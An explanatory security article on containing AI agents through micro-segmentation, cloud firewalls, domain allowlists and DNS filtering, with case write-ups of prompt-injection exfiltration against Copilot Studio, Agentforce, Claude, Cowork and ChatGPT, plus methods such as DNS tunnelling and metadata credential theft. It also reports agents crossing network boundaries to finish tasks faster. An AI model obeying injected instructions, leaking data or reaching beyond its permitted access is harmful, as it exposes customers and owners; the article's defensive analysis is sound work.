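Security groups and network equipment need no extra software on the host, so they are quick to introduce. The segmentation vendor Elisity acknowledges that this kind of enforcement doesn't show which process opened a connection and can't read the request inside it. If a program downloaded by a skill connects to the invoice database on the permitted port, a security group allows the connection just as it would allow the agent's.

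Process-level products close that gap. Akamai says its product, Guardicore Segmentation, binds each rule to a cryptographic identity for the process, so a rogue program can't use a port that belongs to an authorised one. This would stop the downloaded program, but not a malicious skill that starts the standard database client, if the rule permits that client because the agent needs it. The owner could forbid the client and route every query through one narrow tool, but this would make the agent less flexible.

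Some products restrict network access in the agent's own sandbox. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's NemoClaw, released as an early preview in March 2026, gives the agent a separate network environment in the kernel and blocks outbound connections that an operator hasn't approved.

CISA says most organisations will have to combine methods because no single one suits every environment. For one rented virtual machine, a security group and a host firewall rule for the agent's account provide a lot of protection at little cost.

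### Counting what the agent can reach

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance* (2026) describes the aim of micro-segmentation as reducing unnecessary reachability. A company can find where a policy is weaker than it looks by counting what each host can reach.

Take a flat network of 20 workloads that each offer five services, such as a database, a file share or a remote login. The numbers are invented. The agent host is one of the 20, so it can connect to

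(20 − 1) × 5 = 95 services.

The company writes a policy that lets the agent host connect to only three systems: the invoice database, a log collector and a tool server. This cuts the number of systems the host can reach directly by 97%.

But the tool server also makes its own connections. Suppose it can reach 12 further services because other teams use it too. An attacker who steers the agent may be able to get the tool server to contact those 12, which brings the total to 3 + 12 = 15. The rules on the agent host don't affect these further connections, because the tool server opens them.

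| Rules in place | Direct reach | Added through the tool server | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Agent host restricted, tool server on the flat network | 3 | 88 | 91 |
| Agent host restricted, tool server able to reach 12 more | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Agent host restricted, tool server limited to 2 more | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The 88 in the table counts services on the 18 workloads other than the agent host and the tool server. Those workloads offer 90 services, two of which the agent could already reach directly. So a company that restricts its agent host but not its tool server may remove only four of 95 services from an attacker's reach. An attacker who takes over the tool server completely regains those four, because they are the other services on that machine.

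A full count starts with the services the agent host can reach, adds what those machines can reach, and repeats until there is nothing new to add. The example stops after one extra hop, on the assumption that the databases and other services at the end don't open connections themselves.

The total is a worst case, because what a steered agent can reach also depends on the functions each tool server offers. A server that only looks up invoices by number gives the agent very little, even if its network rules are loose. A function that fetches any address or runs any database query gives the agent nearly everything the server can reach. Bugs can turn a narrow function into a broad one. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) warns that tools with weak input checks expose familiar flaws such as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request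 to an address the attacker chooses. The survey cites a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution across 11 frameworks.

Sharing a tool server causes a further problem. Suppose an invoice agent and a personnel agent sit in separate segments, with no permitted connection between them, but both use the same tool server. That server needs access to both the invoice and personnel databases. A hidden instruction in an invoice could lead the invoice agent to ask the server for salary records. The personnel database would then receive a normal request from a permitted machine, with nothing to show that it originated with the invoice agent.

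The tool server therefore needs its own rules that allow only what its tools require. Separate servers for the two departments would keep the segments apart. If the company keeps one server, that server has to check which agent is calling before it fetches anything, and a network rule can't do that.

### The metadata service and the cloud management interface

The count of 95 covers only other workloads, so it leaves out one sensitive destination, the cloud provider's instance metadata service. Programs on a virtual machine can query this service for information about the machine. On AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, its usual address is 169.254.169.254. If the owner has given the machine a cloud role, which is a set of permissions in the cloud account, the service also provides temporary credentials for that role.

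This works well for ordinary software because nobody has to store a permanent key on the disk. On an agent host, a steered agent could use a short web request from its shell to get a working cloud credential, then paste the credential into a chat message.

An AWS security group can't block this, because security groups don't filter traffic to the metadata service. The safest choice is to give the agent host no role, so the service has no credentials to provide. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which describes how the company isolates its own agents, makes the general point that credentials can't be stolen from a sandbox if they never enter it, whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker. If other software on the machine needs the role, a host firewall can block the agent's user account from reaching the service while allowing other accounts, but only if the agent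 lacks administrator rights.

AWS also has a newer version of the service, IMDSv2, which requires a program to first get a session token using a different type of web request. Azure and Google Cloud require a special header. These measures defeat many simple forgery attacks, because a tool that only fetches pages can't send the required request. They do little against an agent with a shell, which can send any request. The tool server needs the same attention, since a forged request there may return credentials for the server's own role, which could well have more permissions than the agent's.

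The credentials are valuable because they work on the cloud management interface, the provider's API for creating and changing machines, storage and permissions. An agent with a broad enough role can tell the provider to copy the payroll database's disk and attach the copy to a machine the agent controls, even if it has no network path to the database. It may also be able to add a security group rule that lets itself in. Both actions require only an encrypted connection from the agent host to the provider, so the rules between machines don't stop them. Dehghantanha's survey also links over-broad cloud tokens to lateral movement.

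The main remedy is to limit permissions. The agent's role should cover only the few actions it needs, and the right to change network rules should belong to an account the agent can't use. Filtering the host's outbound traffic can also block its access to the management interface, but an attacker may still be able to use a stolen credential from their own computer.

### What permitted connections let through

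Harmful requests can still travel over the three connections that remain after segmentation, which the agent uses for its work. A rule that opens port 5432 to the invoice database allows both a query for unpaid invoices and a command to delete them all. Anthropic concluded from its own experience that allowing a destination is better understood as granting capabilities, because the agent can use every function available there.

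The service at the other end has to limit those functions. The database can give the agent a read-only account. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, recommends going further and offering the agent a prepared query with blanks to fill in, so that it can't write its own database commands.

The list of permitted connections also goes out of date faster than it would for a conventional server. An invoice program connects to the same places until someone releases a new version, but an agent's owner can give it a new kind of task in one sentence. If the owner asks it to compare the invoices with customer records, the agent will try to connect to a database that isn't on the list. Somebody then permits the connection so the agent can finish the task, and it may stay permitted for years.

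Schiffer, a security architect at Akamai, ran six agents on a Mac mini at home and found that keeping them to their assigned knowledge base took constant tuning. Even with no attacker involved, the agents tried to query outside resources or cross boundaries to finish tasks faster. A refused connection on an agent host is therefore worth looking at, but it is weak evidence of an attack.

CISA advises companies to define and test segmentation rules whenever they deploy an application, and to review the rules periodically. For an agent, adding a skill or a new kind of task should count as a deployment. Resilient Cyber argues that agents need time limits as well as network boundaries, with credentials that expire after a task. Segmentation rules could expire in the same way, so that a path opened for the quarterly accounts closes automatically when they are done.

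### Barrier or backstop

Vendors and security writers disagree about how much protection all this provides, and much of the argument concerns guidance that Anthropic published in 2026.

In *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents*, Abrams (2026), who markets micro-segmentation for Akamai, calls it "a definitive security barrier" against unnecessary internal traffic. The argument starts from a test in Anthropic's guidance of whether a control makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. Rate limits and unusual port numbers only delay an automated attacker, which can keep trying with little effort. If the network refuses a connection outright, repeated attempts also fail.

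Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (April 2026) gives this argument some support, since it favours having no network path over having one that is merely inconvenient. But it puts its main emphasis on isolating services by identity. It says every workload should have its own cryptographic identity, and every service should accept connections only from the callers named in its policy. Anthropic writes that segmentation can still limit the damage, "but it is a backstop".

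A fuller guide from Anthropic followed in May. Its introductory page, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), warns that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing permissions they legitimately hold. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) summarises the reasoning on segmentation, which is that an attacker who reaches a network boundary will get through it if the services on the other side accept any caller. In Pomerium's summary, identity-based isolation belongs to the lowest of three levels of protection, the minimum for a small deployment, and the next level adds a separate sandbox for each agent. Pomerium sells an access proxy that checks identity, so this ranking suits its business.

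Akamai accepts the ranking but words it differently. It describes the guidance as making granular, identity-based isolation the primary control and "traditional coarse network segmentation" the backstop. Anthropic's April text uses only the term "network segmentation", as does Pomerium's summary of the May guide. The added adjectives help Akamai commercially, because they let its process-level product count as a primary control. There is a fair case for counting it as one. If the product checks a cryptographic identity and enforces the rule at both ends, as Akamai says, it does much of what Anthropic asks for.

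*Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*, from the identity-security trade group IDSA, applies the same test and reaches the opposite conclusion. It lists network segmentation among the controls that merely create friction.

The reachability example shows how segmentation can be both a barrier and friction. The agent can reach 15 services in total. Segmentation is a barrier to the other 80, as long as the rules hold and the attacker can't bypass them through the management interface. It adds friction for the 12 services behind the tool server, which take an extra step to reach, and doesn't obstruct access to the three permitted ones. A company has to do this count for its own network to know whether it has bought a barrier.

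Abrams's strongest claim, that process-level rules are a "silver bullet" for tool chaining, is harder to defend. In tool chaining, an attacker gets an agent to combine two permitted tools, for example by reading customer records and then e-mailing them out. The expected processes make the expected connections, so the rules would allow them. Abrams also proposes isolating the tools that can send data out from the places where the data is stored. That helps only if no single agent can use both, because an agent that can would carry the data across. Splitting the work between two agents would prevent this if the one reading customer records can't pass them to the one sending mail.

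Segmentation can stop an agent that holds valid credentials. If the rules block connections from the agent host to the payroll database, a valid password is useless from that host because the login request never arrives. Aembit, an identity vendor, overstates its case when it argues that segmentation does little against an agent with valid credentials for services in several segments. That is true only where the rules permit the connections. Identity checks can stop a caller that is able to reach a service but shouldn't use it. Each control can handle a situation in which the other fails, which is a better reason for having both than either group of vendors gives.

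Endorsements of segmentation are much easier to find than measurements of its effect. TechIntelPro reports an Enterprise Management Associates survey in which 96% of 145 IT professionals considered segmentation critical for cyber defence, but the survey measures opinion, and the article promotes the segmentation vendor Zero Networks. CISA's examples describe how agencies adopted segmentation but give no figures for attack paths before and after. The 97% reduction in the example above was calculated for an invented network. It doesn't mean 97% fewer successful attacks, because an attacker needs only one useful path, and the remaining paths were kept because they lead to something the agent uses.

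A company can at least test its own rules by trying all 95 connections from the agent's account on the host, confirming that 92 fail, and then repeating the test from the tool server. The result applies only to that network on that day, but the test will catch a rule that someone opened for a task and left open afterward, or a policy still running in permissive mode.

Many companies are not yet at the point of choosing between segmentation and identity-based isolation. Resilient Cyber's author, who worked for years on security for US federal agencies, thinks that most organisations are still in the lowest two of CISA's four stages of zero-trust maturity, and that many large ones still struggle to segment ordinary workloads. If such a company puts an agent on its existing flat network, the agent starts with access to all 95 services. Restricting one new host and its tool server takes far less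 work than redesigning the whole network, and can be done before the agent gets its first task.

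## What does a cloud firewall add to traffic entering and leaving?

Even a tightly segmented agent host needs internet access to reach its model and its owner's chat app, and a coding agent also downloads packages from public registries. A cloud firewall can filter inbound traffic more easily than outbound traffic, because hardly anyone has a good reason to connect to an agent host.

### Closing the inbound side

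Tencent Cloud recommends inbound firewall rules for OpenClaw that allow remote logins and connections to the agent's dashboard only from the owner's IP address, allow encrypted web traffic if the owner has set it up, and block everything else. Some chat platforms deliver messages by connecting to the host, and the rules open that port only to the platform's addresses. An owner whose address keeps changing can instead use a setup Alibaba Cloud suggests, in which a web server in front of OpenClaw requires a login before forwarding any traffic.

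A cloud firewall normally tracks the connections a host opens and lets the replies back in, so a host with every inbound port closed can still browse the web. Injected text gets in the same way. A web page with hidden instructions is a reply to the agent's request, and a stranger's Telegram message can arrive over a connection that the host opened to Telegram. The firewall can't distinguish the stranger's messages from the owner's on that connection, so Alibaba Cloud tells owners to list the permitted senders in OpenClaw's settings.

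On ports that have to stay open, some firewalls also check traffic for known attacks. Azure Firewall Premium, described in Microsoft's *Azure Firewall Premium features implementation guide*, compares traffic with over 67,000 signatures, patterns such as a sequence of bytes that a particular exploit sends. Microsoft adds 20 to 40 or more a day. When a new flaw becomes public, an administrator can search for its CVE number (the public identifier of a vulnerability) and set any matching signature to block, which gives some protection until the patch is installed.

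According to AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration*, several organised groups began trying to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web technology, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. A signature helps only once somebody has studied the attack and written one, and there may be little time to do that. The firewall also can't match most signatures against traffic that it hasn't decrypted. For inbound web traffic, Microsoft suggests a separate web application firewall. Closing a port should come first because it also stops attacks that nobody has studied yet.

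### A way in through the owner's browser

CVE-2026-25253, the one-click flaw in OpenClaw, shows why a closed port isn't always enough. OpenClaw has a control page that the owner opens in a browser. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) states that before version 2026.1.29, this page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, connected to that address without asking, and sent the connection token. If the owner clicked a link that listed the attacker's server as the gateway, the token went to the attacker.

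With the token, the attacker could loosen OpenClaw's sandbox and tool settings and run commands on the gateway's machine. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), which reproduces OpenClaw's advisory, states that this worked even when the gateway accepted connections only from its own machine. The attacker could reach the gateway through the owner's browser, which had access to both the attacker's site and the gateway.

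The same reasoning applies to a rented server that accepts connections only from the owner's home. That rule stops an attacker who tries the stolen token from another network, but it allows a connection through the owner's browser, because that connection comes from the permitted address. Outbound filtering on the server doesn't stop the token from being stolen, because the token leaves from the owner's laptop.

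Only a software update removes the flaw. OpenClaw released one on 30 January 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the control page now prompts the owner to confirm a new gateway address. NVD published its record of the flaw two days later, so anyone who updated promptly was already protected by then.

### One outbound connection, step by step

Outbound filtering is harder because the agent needs some internet access to be useful. Suppose a coding agent on AWS installs a Python package from the public registry at pypi.org. The route below follows HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), a repost of AWS's walkthrough.

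1. **Name lookup.** The host asks the cloud's resolver, the service that answers DNS queries, for the address of pypi.org. A filter on the resolver can read the name and refuse to answer. It learns nothing about what the host wants to send.
2. **Route.** The host has no public address, and the network's route table sends all its internet traffic by way of the firewall. At this point the firewall can read the source and destination addresses, the port and the protocol.
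3. **Name check.** Most web traffic uses TLS encryption, but the host's first TLS message normally contains the name of the server in plain text. Engineers call this field the SNI. The firewall compares it with the allowlist.
4. **Decryption, if the customer has turned it on.** The firewall answers in place of pypi.org with a certificate it has made itself, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. Between the two connections it can read the full web address, the headers and the content.
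5. **Verdict and log entry.** The firewall forwards the traffic or drops it. The log can record the source, destination, time and action, and for a blocked connection usually the rule responsible.

The log is useful even when the firewall has blocked everything it should. One research team learned from an Alibaba Cloud firewall alarm that something was wrong with an agent.

The host supplies the name that the firewall checks, so a malicious program can put "pypi.org" in the SNI field while connecting to the attacker's address, and a basic domain rule will let it through. AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall* describes a newer option that closes this gap. Customers must add it to an allowlist rule, which then permits a connection only if the name is on the list and the resolver returned that address for that name.

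Without decryption, the firewall has to let the host and the server complete their opening exchange, because the host sends the SNI only afterward. AWS warns in its walkthrough against a stricter default that drops the first packets, since the firewall would then never receive the name. With decryption on, the firewall originally connected to the server before checking the name. The server could therefore detect a connection that the firewall was about to refuse, and AWS acknowledged that a skilled attacker might use this brief gap to get around the rules. A setting called session holding, available since September 2025 according to AWS's *Document history for Amazon Network Firewall*, makes the firewall check the name before it connects.

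### Why name lookups need their own filter

On AWS, DNS lookups through the cloud's resolver bypass the firewall, so an attacker can use them to get data out without connecting to a forbidden server.

In DNS tunnelling, the attacker registers a domain, say `collector.example`, and runs the name server that answers for it. Injected text then gets the agent to look up a longer name, such as `k7f2q9.collector.example`, whose first part is a piece of a stolen key. The cloud's resolver has no answer stored for that name, so it sends the query to the attacker's name server, where the attacker reads the piece of the key. Each part of a domain name can hold up to 63 characters, so a short password or key may need only one lookup.

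AWS sells a separate filter for the resolver, Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall. It can block lookups of every domain name that isn't on an allowlist, or look for suspicious names. According to AWS, ordinary domain names tend to contain real words, while names made for tunnelling often look random. An allowlist is more dependable for an agent with a known job, because it doesn't rely on recognising a stolen key encoded in a domain name.

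The host could also send its lookup directly to another name server on the internet. That traffic bypasses the resolver's filter but passes through the network firewall, which can block port 53, the usual port for lookups. The company therefore needs both the filter and the firewall rule. A lookup hidden inside ordinary encrypted web traffic would go to port 443 instead, where the domain allowlist should block it.

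Some companies may want to use only the lookup filter because it is cheap. AWS's *Network architecture*, the documentation of a sample platform for coding agents, puts the filter at under $1 a month, compared with about $274 a month for each endpoint of AWS's network firewall. The sample uses the lookup filter alone, and according to the documentation, a direct connection to a numeric address gets past it. AWS considers this acceptable for a "confused agent", which will use domain names, but not for a sophisticated adversary. Prompt injection has elements of both, because an attacker deliberately confuses the agent and needs no sophistication to give it a numeric address. A company worried about prompt injection should therefore pay for the network firewall too, or find another way to block direct connections.

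### Connections that resist decryption

Decryption works only if the program on the host accepts the firewall's substitute certificate. Many programs use the operating system's list of trusted certificate authorities, where an administrator can add the firewall's, but others have their own list. AWS's *Troubleshooting TLS inspection* reports that some AWS client programs produce certificate errors for this reason, and gives a setting that fixes them. A program that pins its connection accepts only a particular certificate or key, so it will reject the firewall's however the machine is set up. The company then has to exempt that destination from decryption or do without the program.

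Encrypted Client Hello, a newer privacy feature, hides the real server name inside the first TLS message. According to AWS's *Considerations when working with TLS inspection configurations in Amazon Network Firewall*, a decrypting firewall closes the connection if it can't find a server name. The firewall also can't decrypt QUIC, a faster alternative to the usual web connection, so AWS suggests blocking it or configuring programs not to use it.

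Decryption can even break the cloud providers' own agent services. Microsoft tells customers running agents on its Foundry platform to make sure the firewall doesn't add a self-signed certificate when it decrypts traffic. The network-security vendor Aviatrix found that decrypting all traffic for Azure's hosted agents interferes with fetching login tokens and container images.

### An allowlist for a coding agent

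A small coding agent might need four services. The allowlist below allows connections only to their domain names on port 443, and the resolver answers queries only for those names.

| Service | Permitted names |
|---|---|
| Model API | `api.anthropic.com` |
| Code host | `github.com`, `api.github.com` |
| Package registry | `pypi.org`, `files.pythonhosted.org` |
| Chat service | `api.telegram.org` |

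The registry needs two names because the index and the package files are on different servers. If the owner lists only the index server, the agent can find a package but can't download it.

Now suppose the agent, or some program it has started, tries four connections. The customer hasn't turned on decryption.

| Attempt | Destination | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload a file to an unknown server | `collector.example`, port 443 | Refused | The name isn't on the list |
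| Download a package from the approved registry | `files.pythonhosted.org`, port 443 | Allowed | The name is on the list |
| Push code to a stranger's account on the approved code host | `github.com`, port 443 | Allowed | The name is on the list |
| Look up a name through an unapproved name server | `203.0.113.53`, port 53 | Refused | Only the cloud's resolver may receive lookups |

The refused upload is the kind of theft an allowlist is best at preventing, because the firewall blocks any server not on the list, however the attacker persuaded the agent and whether or not anyone has seen the server before.

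Allowing a package download doesn't make the package safe, since anybody can publish on PyPI. AWS's walkthrough uses the entry `.pypi.org`, and the leading dot admits every subdomain, including `upload.pypi.org`, the server that accepts new packages. An agent with that entry could publish a stolen file as a package under an attacker's account. The two exact names in the table let the agent install packages but not publish them. Using exact names doesn't block publishing to npm, the main JavaScript registry, because it accepts downloads and uploads at the same name.

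The push to a stranger's account is the hardest case. Both the owner's repository and the attacker's are on github.com, and the account name appears only in the encrypted part of the connection, so a domain rule can't distinguish a leak of the company's source code from the agent's normal work. Researchers have documented leaks through approved services. Giving the agent a narrow GitHub credential doesn't prevent the leak, because the attacker can include a credential for their own account in the injected text.

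If it decrypts traffic, GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, a filter for coding agents, can restrict access to particular paths within a domain. A company could then allow only the part of github.com under its own name. But some GitHub API requests, such as one that creates a shared snippet, have no account name in the path. The credential determines the account, so a path rule would have to block those requests altogether.

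The AWS walkthrough warns that a firewall entry for `.amazonaws.com` lets the agent reach public storage belonging to any AWS customer. A customer can instead send storage traffic over a private connection inside AWS and attach a policy that blocks access to storage buckets outside its own organisation. This policy checks whose account receives the data, which a domain rule can't do, and it applies regardless of whose credentials the request uses. The firewall's allowlist must then leave out the general `.amazonaws.com` entry, or data may take the public route. AWS can offer this check because it runs both the network and the storage, but a firewall has no comparable way to check who owns a GitHub or Telegram account.

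### A vendor's design for OpenClaw

Aviatrix has published a design for OpenClaw on AWS that combines most of these rules. The virtual machine has no public address, and administrators log in through an AWS management service, so no login port is open to the internet. The network sends all outbound traffic to an Aviatrix gateway, a separate machine that the agent can't switch off.

The gateway checks its rules in order. It first blocks a list of unapproved model providers, then permits DNS lookups through the cloud's resolver and blocks all other DNS lookups. It then permits traffic to approved groups of destinations, such as AWS services, approved models, package registries and business applications, and blocks everything else. The final rule would block unapproved model providers anyway, but with a separate rule at the top, the log shows why the traffic was blocked, and the block still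 works if somebody later adds a broad permission further down.

Aviatrix sets up different groups for different jobs. A coding agent gets access to the code host and the package registries, while a customer-support agent gets access to the ticketing system, and to registries only if it needs them. The customer starts in a monitoring mode, like the permissive mode that CISA suggests for segmentation rules. Someone reviews each new destination before it goes on the list, and then the customer turns on enforcement.

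The design is sound within its scope, but Aviatrix has tested it only in a lab and overstates one result. It describes data theft through prompt injection as "closed" by the default refusal. The refusal blocks data sent to the attacker's own domain, but not the push to a stranger's GitHub account, because github.com is on the suggested list for coding agents. Aviatrix's companion document, *Contain OpenClaw, NemoClaw, and Hermes Agents*, is more careful and leaves the content of prompts and the permissions of tools to other controls.

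The starting list includes clawhub.ai, despite that marketplace's history of malicious skills. An owner who has already chosen the agent's skills could remove that entry. The list also includes the regional address of AWS's storage service. That address serves other customers' buckets too, so the design should also include AWS's account-checking policy.

AWS's own walkthrough has much the same structure, with a private network, a forced route and refusal by default. Its sample platform for coding agents also starts in observation mode, and AWS recommends one to two weeks of real use before enforcement. The sample is weaker in two ways. All agents share one list, so a domain allowed for one project is open to every project's agents. And if the lookup filter fails, lookups go through unfiltered. AWS chose this because agent sessions can last up to eight hours and an outage would otherwise end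 them. For a company with confidential code, losing a day's work might do less harm than a leak.

Microsoft offers more help to customers whose firewall isn't ready. It can run Foundry agents inside a managed network that restricts what they can reach. For another agent service, it provides switches that let traffic to package registries or tool servers bypass the customer's own network. The switches are meant for firewalls that filter only by IP address, where an out-of-date address list stops the agent from working. Microsoft calls them "a transitional aid, not a permanent substitute" for filtering by domain name. That is good advice, but customers could easily forget to turn the switches off once the errors stop.

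### What a strict list costs

The first drawback is that some tasks fail. A web page usually loads material from several domains, and AWS found that its own documentation site doesn't display properly unless the allowlist includes the content networks it uses. One of them is cloudfront.net, where any AWS customer, including an attacker, can get an address. Aviatrix warns that a strict list can stop a new machine from starting up for the first time, because its set-up scripts download software from sources that aren't on the list. It recommends installing the software beforehand. AWS's sample allowlist covers Python and JavaScript packages, so a project in Go or Rust would fail until somebody added the right domains.

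When the firewall blocks a request, the agent sees only a failed connection and may try another route. Its owner may not know the cause either. AWS notes that an error page from a permitted site often means the site has blocked automated visitors, in which case expanding the allowlist won't help. Checking the firewall's log before changing a rule avoids some needless additions.

Domains added to the list for one task tend to stay there, as segmentation rules do. In August, AWS (2026) introduced a free count of how often each firewall rule matches traffic. A rule that hasn't matched for months is a good candidate for deletion. But the count is per rule, so when a rule covers a list of many domains, the customer would need the traffic log to see which domains are unused.

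AWS also offers ready-made categories of websites, which it promotes as a way to avoid updating lists by hand. Permitting a category saves work but gives less control over an agent, because it admits many sites the agent has no need to visit, so categories seem more useful for blocking than for permitting. In its advice on preventing data theft, AWS tells customers to permit specific endpoints for agents and avoid broad categories.

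A private package store can reduce the pressure to widen the list. The company copies approved packages to its own server, so the agent needs access only to that server and doesn't have to connect directly to a public registry where strangers can publish. Someone has to maintain the store.

AWS charges an extra hourly rate for decryption, though it dropped an additional charge on the volume of data in February 2026, according to its announcement. The labour may well cost more than the fee. Microsoft's *Enable and configure TLS inspection on Azure Firewall policy* rates the implementation effort as high, partly because every machine behind the firewall has to trust its certificate. Decryption also makes new connections slower to start, and turning it on interrupts those already open.

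Decryption also raises privacy concerns, because the firewall can read the prompts an agent sends to its model and the owner's chat messages, including any passwords or keys in them. If the agent sorts email, the firewall can also read messages from people who never agreed to that. Anyone who steals the firewall's signing key could impersonate almost any website to the machines that trust it. Azure doesn't decrypt traffic to sites in its health, finance, government and education categories unless the customer lists them individually. This protects sensitive records, but the firewall can't inspect what an agent sends to those sites.

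Aviatrix recommends decrypting traffic only where a rule depends on the path within a site. For the coding agent, that would mean decrypting traffic to GitHub but not to the model API or Telegram. The company's firewall could then block most pushes to a stranger's repository without reading anyone's chat messages, but it would not detect a password in one of those messages.

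## Which attacks on agents pass through all three layers?

A customer-service agent must be able to read customer records and email people the company has never dealt with. An attacker who can steer the agent can steal the records using only these two permissions. No unfamiliar program runs for the host sensor to report, and the segmentation rules and firewall allow every connection the agent makes.

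The security company Zenity tested this kind of attack on a replica of a working customer-service agent. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes the original, which McKinsey & Co built on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making agents, and which Microsoft presented as a flagship example. Zenity sent the replica an email containing a prompt injection, and it replied with customer data, according to *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025). The test shows that the design could leak data, but not that any of McKinsey's customers lost data.

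Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes two similar flaws. Text typed into a public Salesforce form, with no login, could lead the company's Agentforce agent to return sales contacts by email. Text in a SharePoint form could lead a Microsoft Copilot agent to email customer data to an attacker (CVE-2026-21520). Both companies have patched their products.

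### One email, three logs

Those agents ran on their vendors' platforms. Suppose instead that a company runs a support agent on its own virtual machine, with all three products switched on and properly configured. One customer asks for a copy of an invoice. Later, a stranger sends an email with a hidden instruction to include other customers' details in the reply, and the agent looks up 40 records and sends them. The values in the table are invented.

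| Log | Invoice request | Injected request | Why the second record looks normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host sensor | Agent's process connects to the customer database, the model provider and the mail service | The same three connections | The agent makes them for every email it answers, and no new program starts |
| Segmentation | Agent host to customer database, port 5432, permitted | The same | The agent can't answer customers without this database |
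| Firewall | Agent host to `mail.example`, port 443, 180 KB, allowed | Agent host to `mail.example`, port 443, 12 KB, allowed | The company has approved the mail service, and the message is small |

The injected email arrives over the connection the agent opened to collect its mail, so closed ports don't keep it out. If the agent looks up customers through a built-in function, the host sensor has no command line to record. The query travels inside the database connection, so the segmentation log doesn't include the number of records it returns.

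An alert for large transfers wouldn't help. Forty records of 300 characters come to about 12 KB, while a legitimate reply with an invoice attached can easily reach 180 KB, so a threshold low enough to catch the records would also flag the reply.

A firewall that decrypts the traffic can inspect the message and the recipient's address. But the recipient is the person who wrote in, and ordinary replies also contain names, addresses and order numbers. A rule that counts customer records might catch a message containing forty of them. To catch a single record sent to the wrong person, the firewall would have to identify whose record it was, and that information is in the customer database.

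Anthropic describes the same difficulty in its own products. After injected text leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request, and Anthropic concludes that there is no signal to find afterward. That is too pessimistic for a company that keeps the agent's conversations, because they contain the injected text. The mail service may also have kept a copy of the reply, though someone would still need a reason to check these records.

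*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and describes the general pattern, in which harm comes from a combination of authorised actions that are each harmless alone. Chu also argues formally that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another. Chu's layers are parts of the agent system, such as its memory and its tools, so the argument doesn't carry over directly to security products. Many attacks also aren't confined to one layer. For example, an injection that makes the agent download a cryptocurrency miner leaves plenty of evidence for a host sensor to find. The email attack leaves so little evidence because every step is part of the agent's job.

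### Leaks through an approved service

A domain rule can't distinguish a company's account on an approved service from an attacker's, as the GitHub example showed. The best-documented real case of this problem involves Claude and Anthropic's own API.

In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger examined the domains that Claude's code-running feature could reach by default. According to *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, the setting was called "Package managers only", and the first entry on its short list of domains was Anthropic's API. Besides answering prompts, that API accepts file uploads and stores each file in the account that the request's key belongs to. In Rehberger's demonstration, a document with hidden instructions got Claude to save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it to Rehberger's account. Anthropic's documentation allowed uploads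 of up to 30 MB.

Rehberger reported this on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope because it considered the leak a model safety issue. Five days later, it confirmed that such leaks were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake. The leak remained open after that. Within two days of Anthropic releasing a preview of Cowork, its agent for general office work, the security company PromptArmor showed that the same upload worked there.

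Anthropic has since fixed this in Cowork. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, and a proxy inside that machine now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. Rehberger had proposed much the same restriction. Anthropic put the check inside the machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. A company's firewall without decryption has even less information, because it receives only the name of the API.

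The fix works for one service, and the owner of that service also controls the agent's machine. Rehberger thought it quite possible that other domains on Claude's default list allowed similar leaks. The owner of a self-hosted agent would need a separate check for every approved service that accepts uploads.

Data can also leak through an approved address without anyone changing the allowlist. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes ForcedLeak, a chain of flaws through which text injected into a sales form could have exposed customer data. Salesforce fixed it by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. If a domain on an allowlist expires, traffic to it is still allowed after someone else registers it. Redirects are a related problem. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) mentions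 an earlier attack, EchoLeak, in which data went to a trusted Microsoft Teams address, which forwarded it to the attacker's server.

### Skills made of instructions

PromptArmor's attack on Cowork also shows that a malicious skill doesn't need to contain a program. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property files and uploads a Word document with hidden instructions, disguised as a skill for analysing them. When the user asks for the analysis, Cowork uploads a loan estimate to the researchers' Anthropic account without asking for approval. The estimate includes financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

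That demonstration used Haiku, a smaller Claude model. In a separate test, PromptArmor used a malicious integration guide to get Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, to leak customer records. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often the attack would succeed.

A malware scanner has nothing to match in such a document. The upload used a standard transfer program, which a host sensor can record on a machine it monitors. On an agent host, that program may run many times a day for legitimate downloads.

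Microsoft provides a search that lists the skills people have installed from ClawHub, starting with those on the fewest machines. This can reveal a skill with a lookalike name or one that nobody approved. The search doesn't examine the instructions in a skill's text, and it wouldn't find a skill that someone uploaded as a document.

Reviewing a tool once isn't enough either. Anthropic points out that an audited connection to GitHub can still deliver a poisoned project description to the model. The connection's code passes every malware check because the harmful text arrives through it later.

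### Agents that a vendor hosts

In the ShadowLeak attack, data leaked by a route that the customer's host sensor and firewall could not record. Radware, which sells network security, tested the attack on ChatGPT while it was connected to a Gmail mailbox and allowed to browse the web. The researchers sent the mailbox an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the user asked ChatGPT to go through the inbox, it followed the instructions and sent names, addresses and other private details to a web address the researchers controlled.

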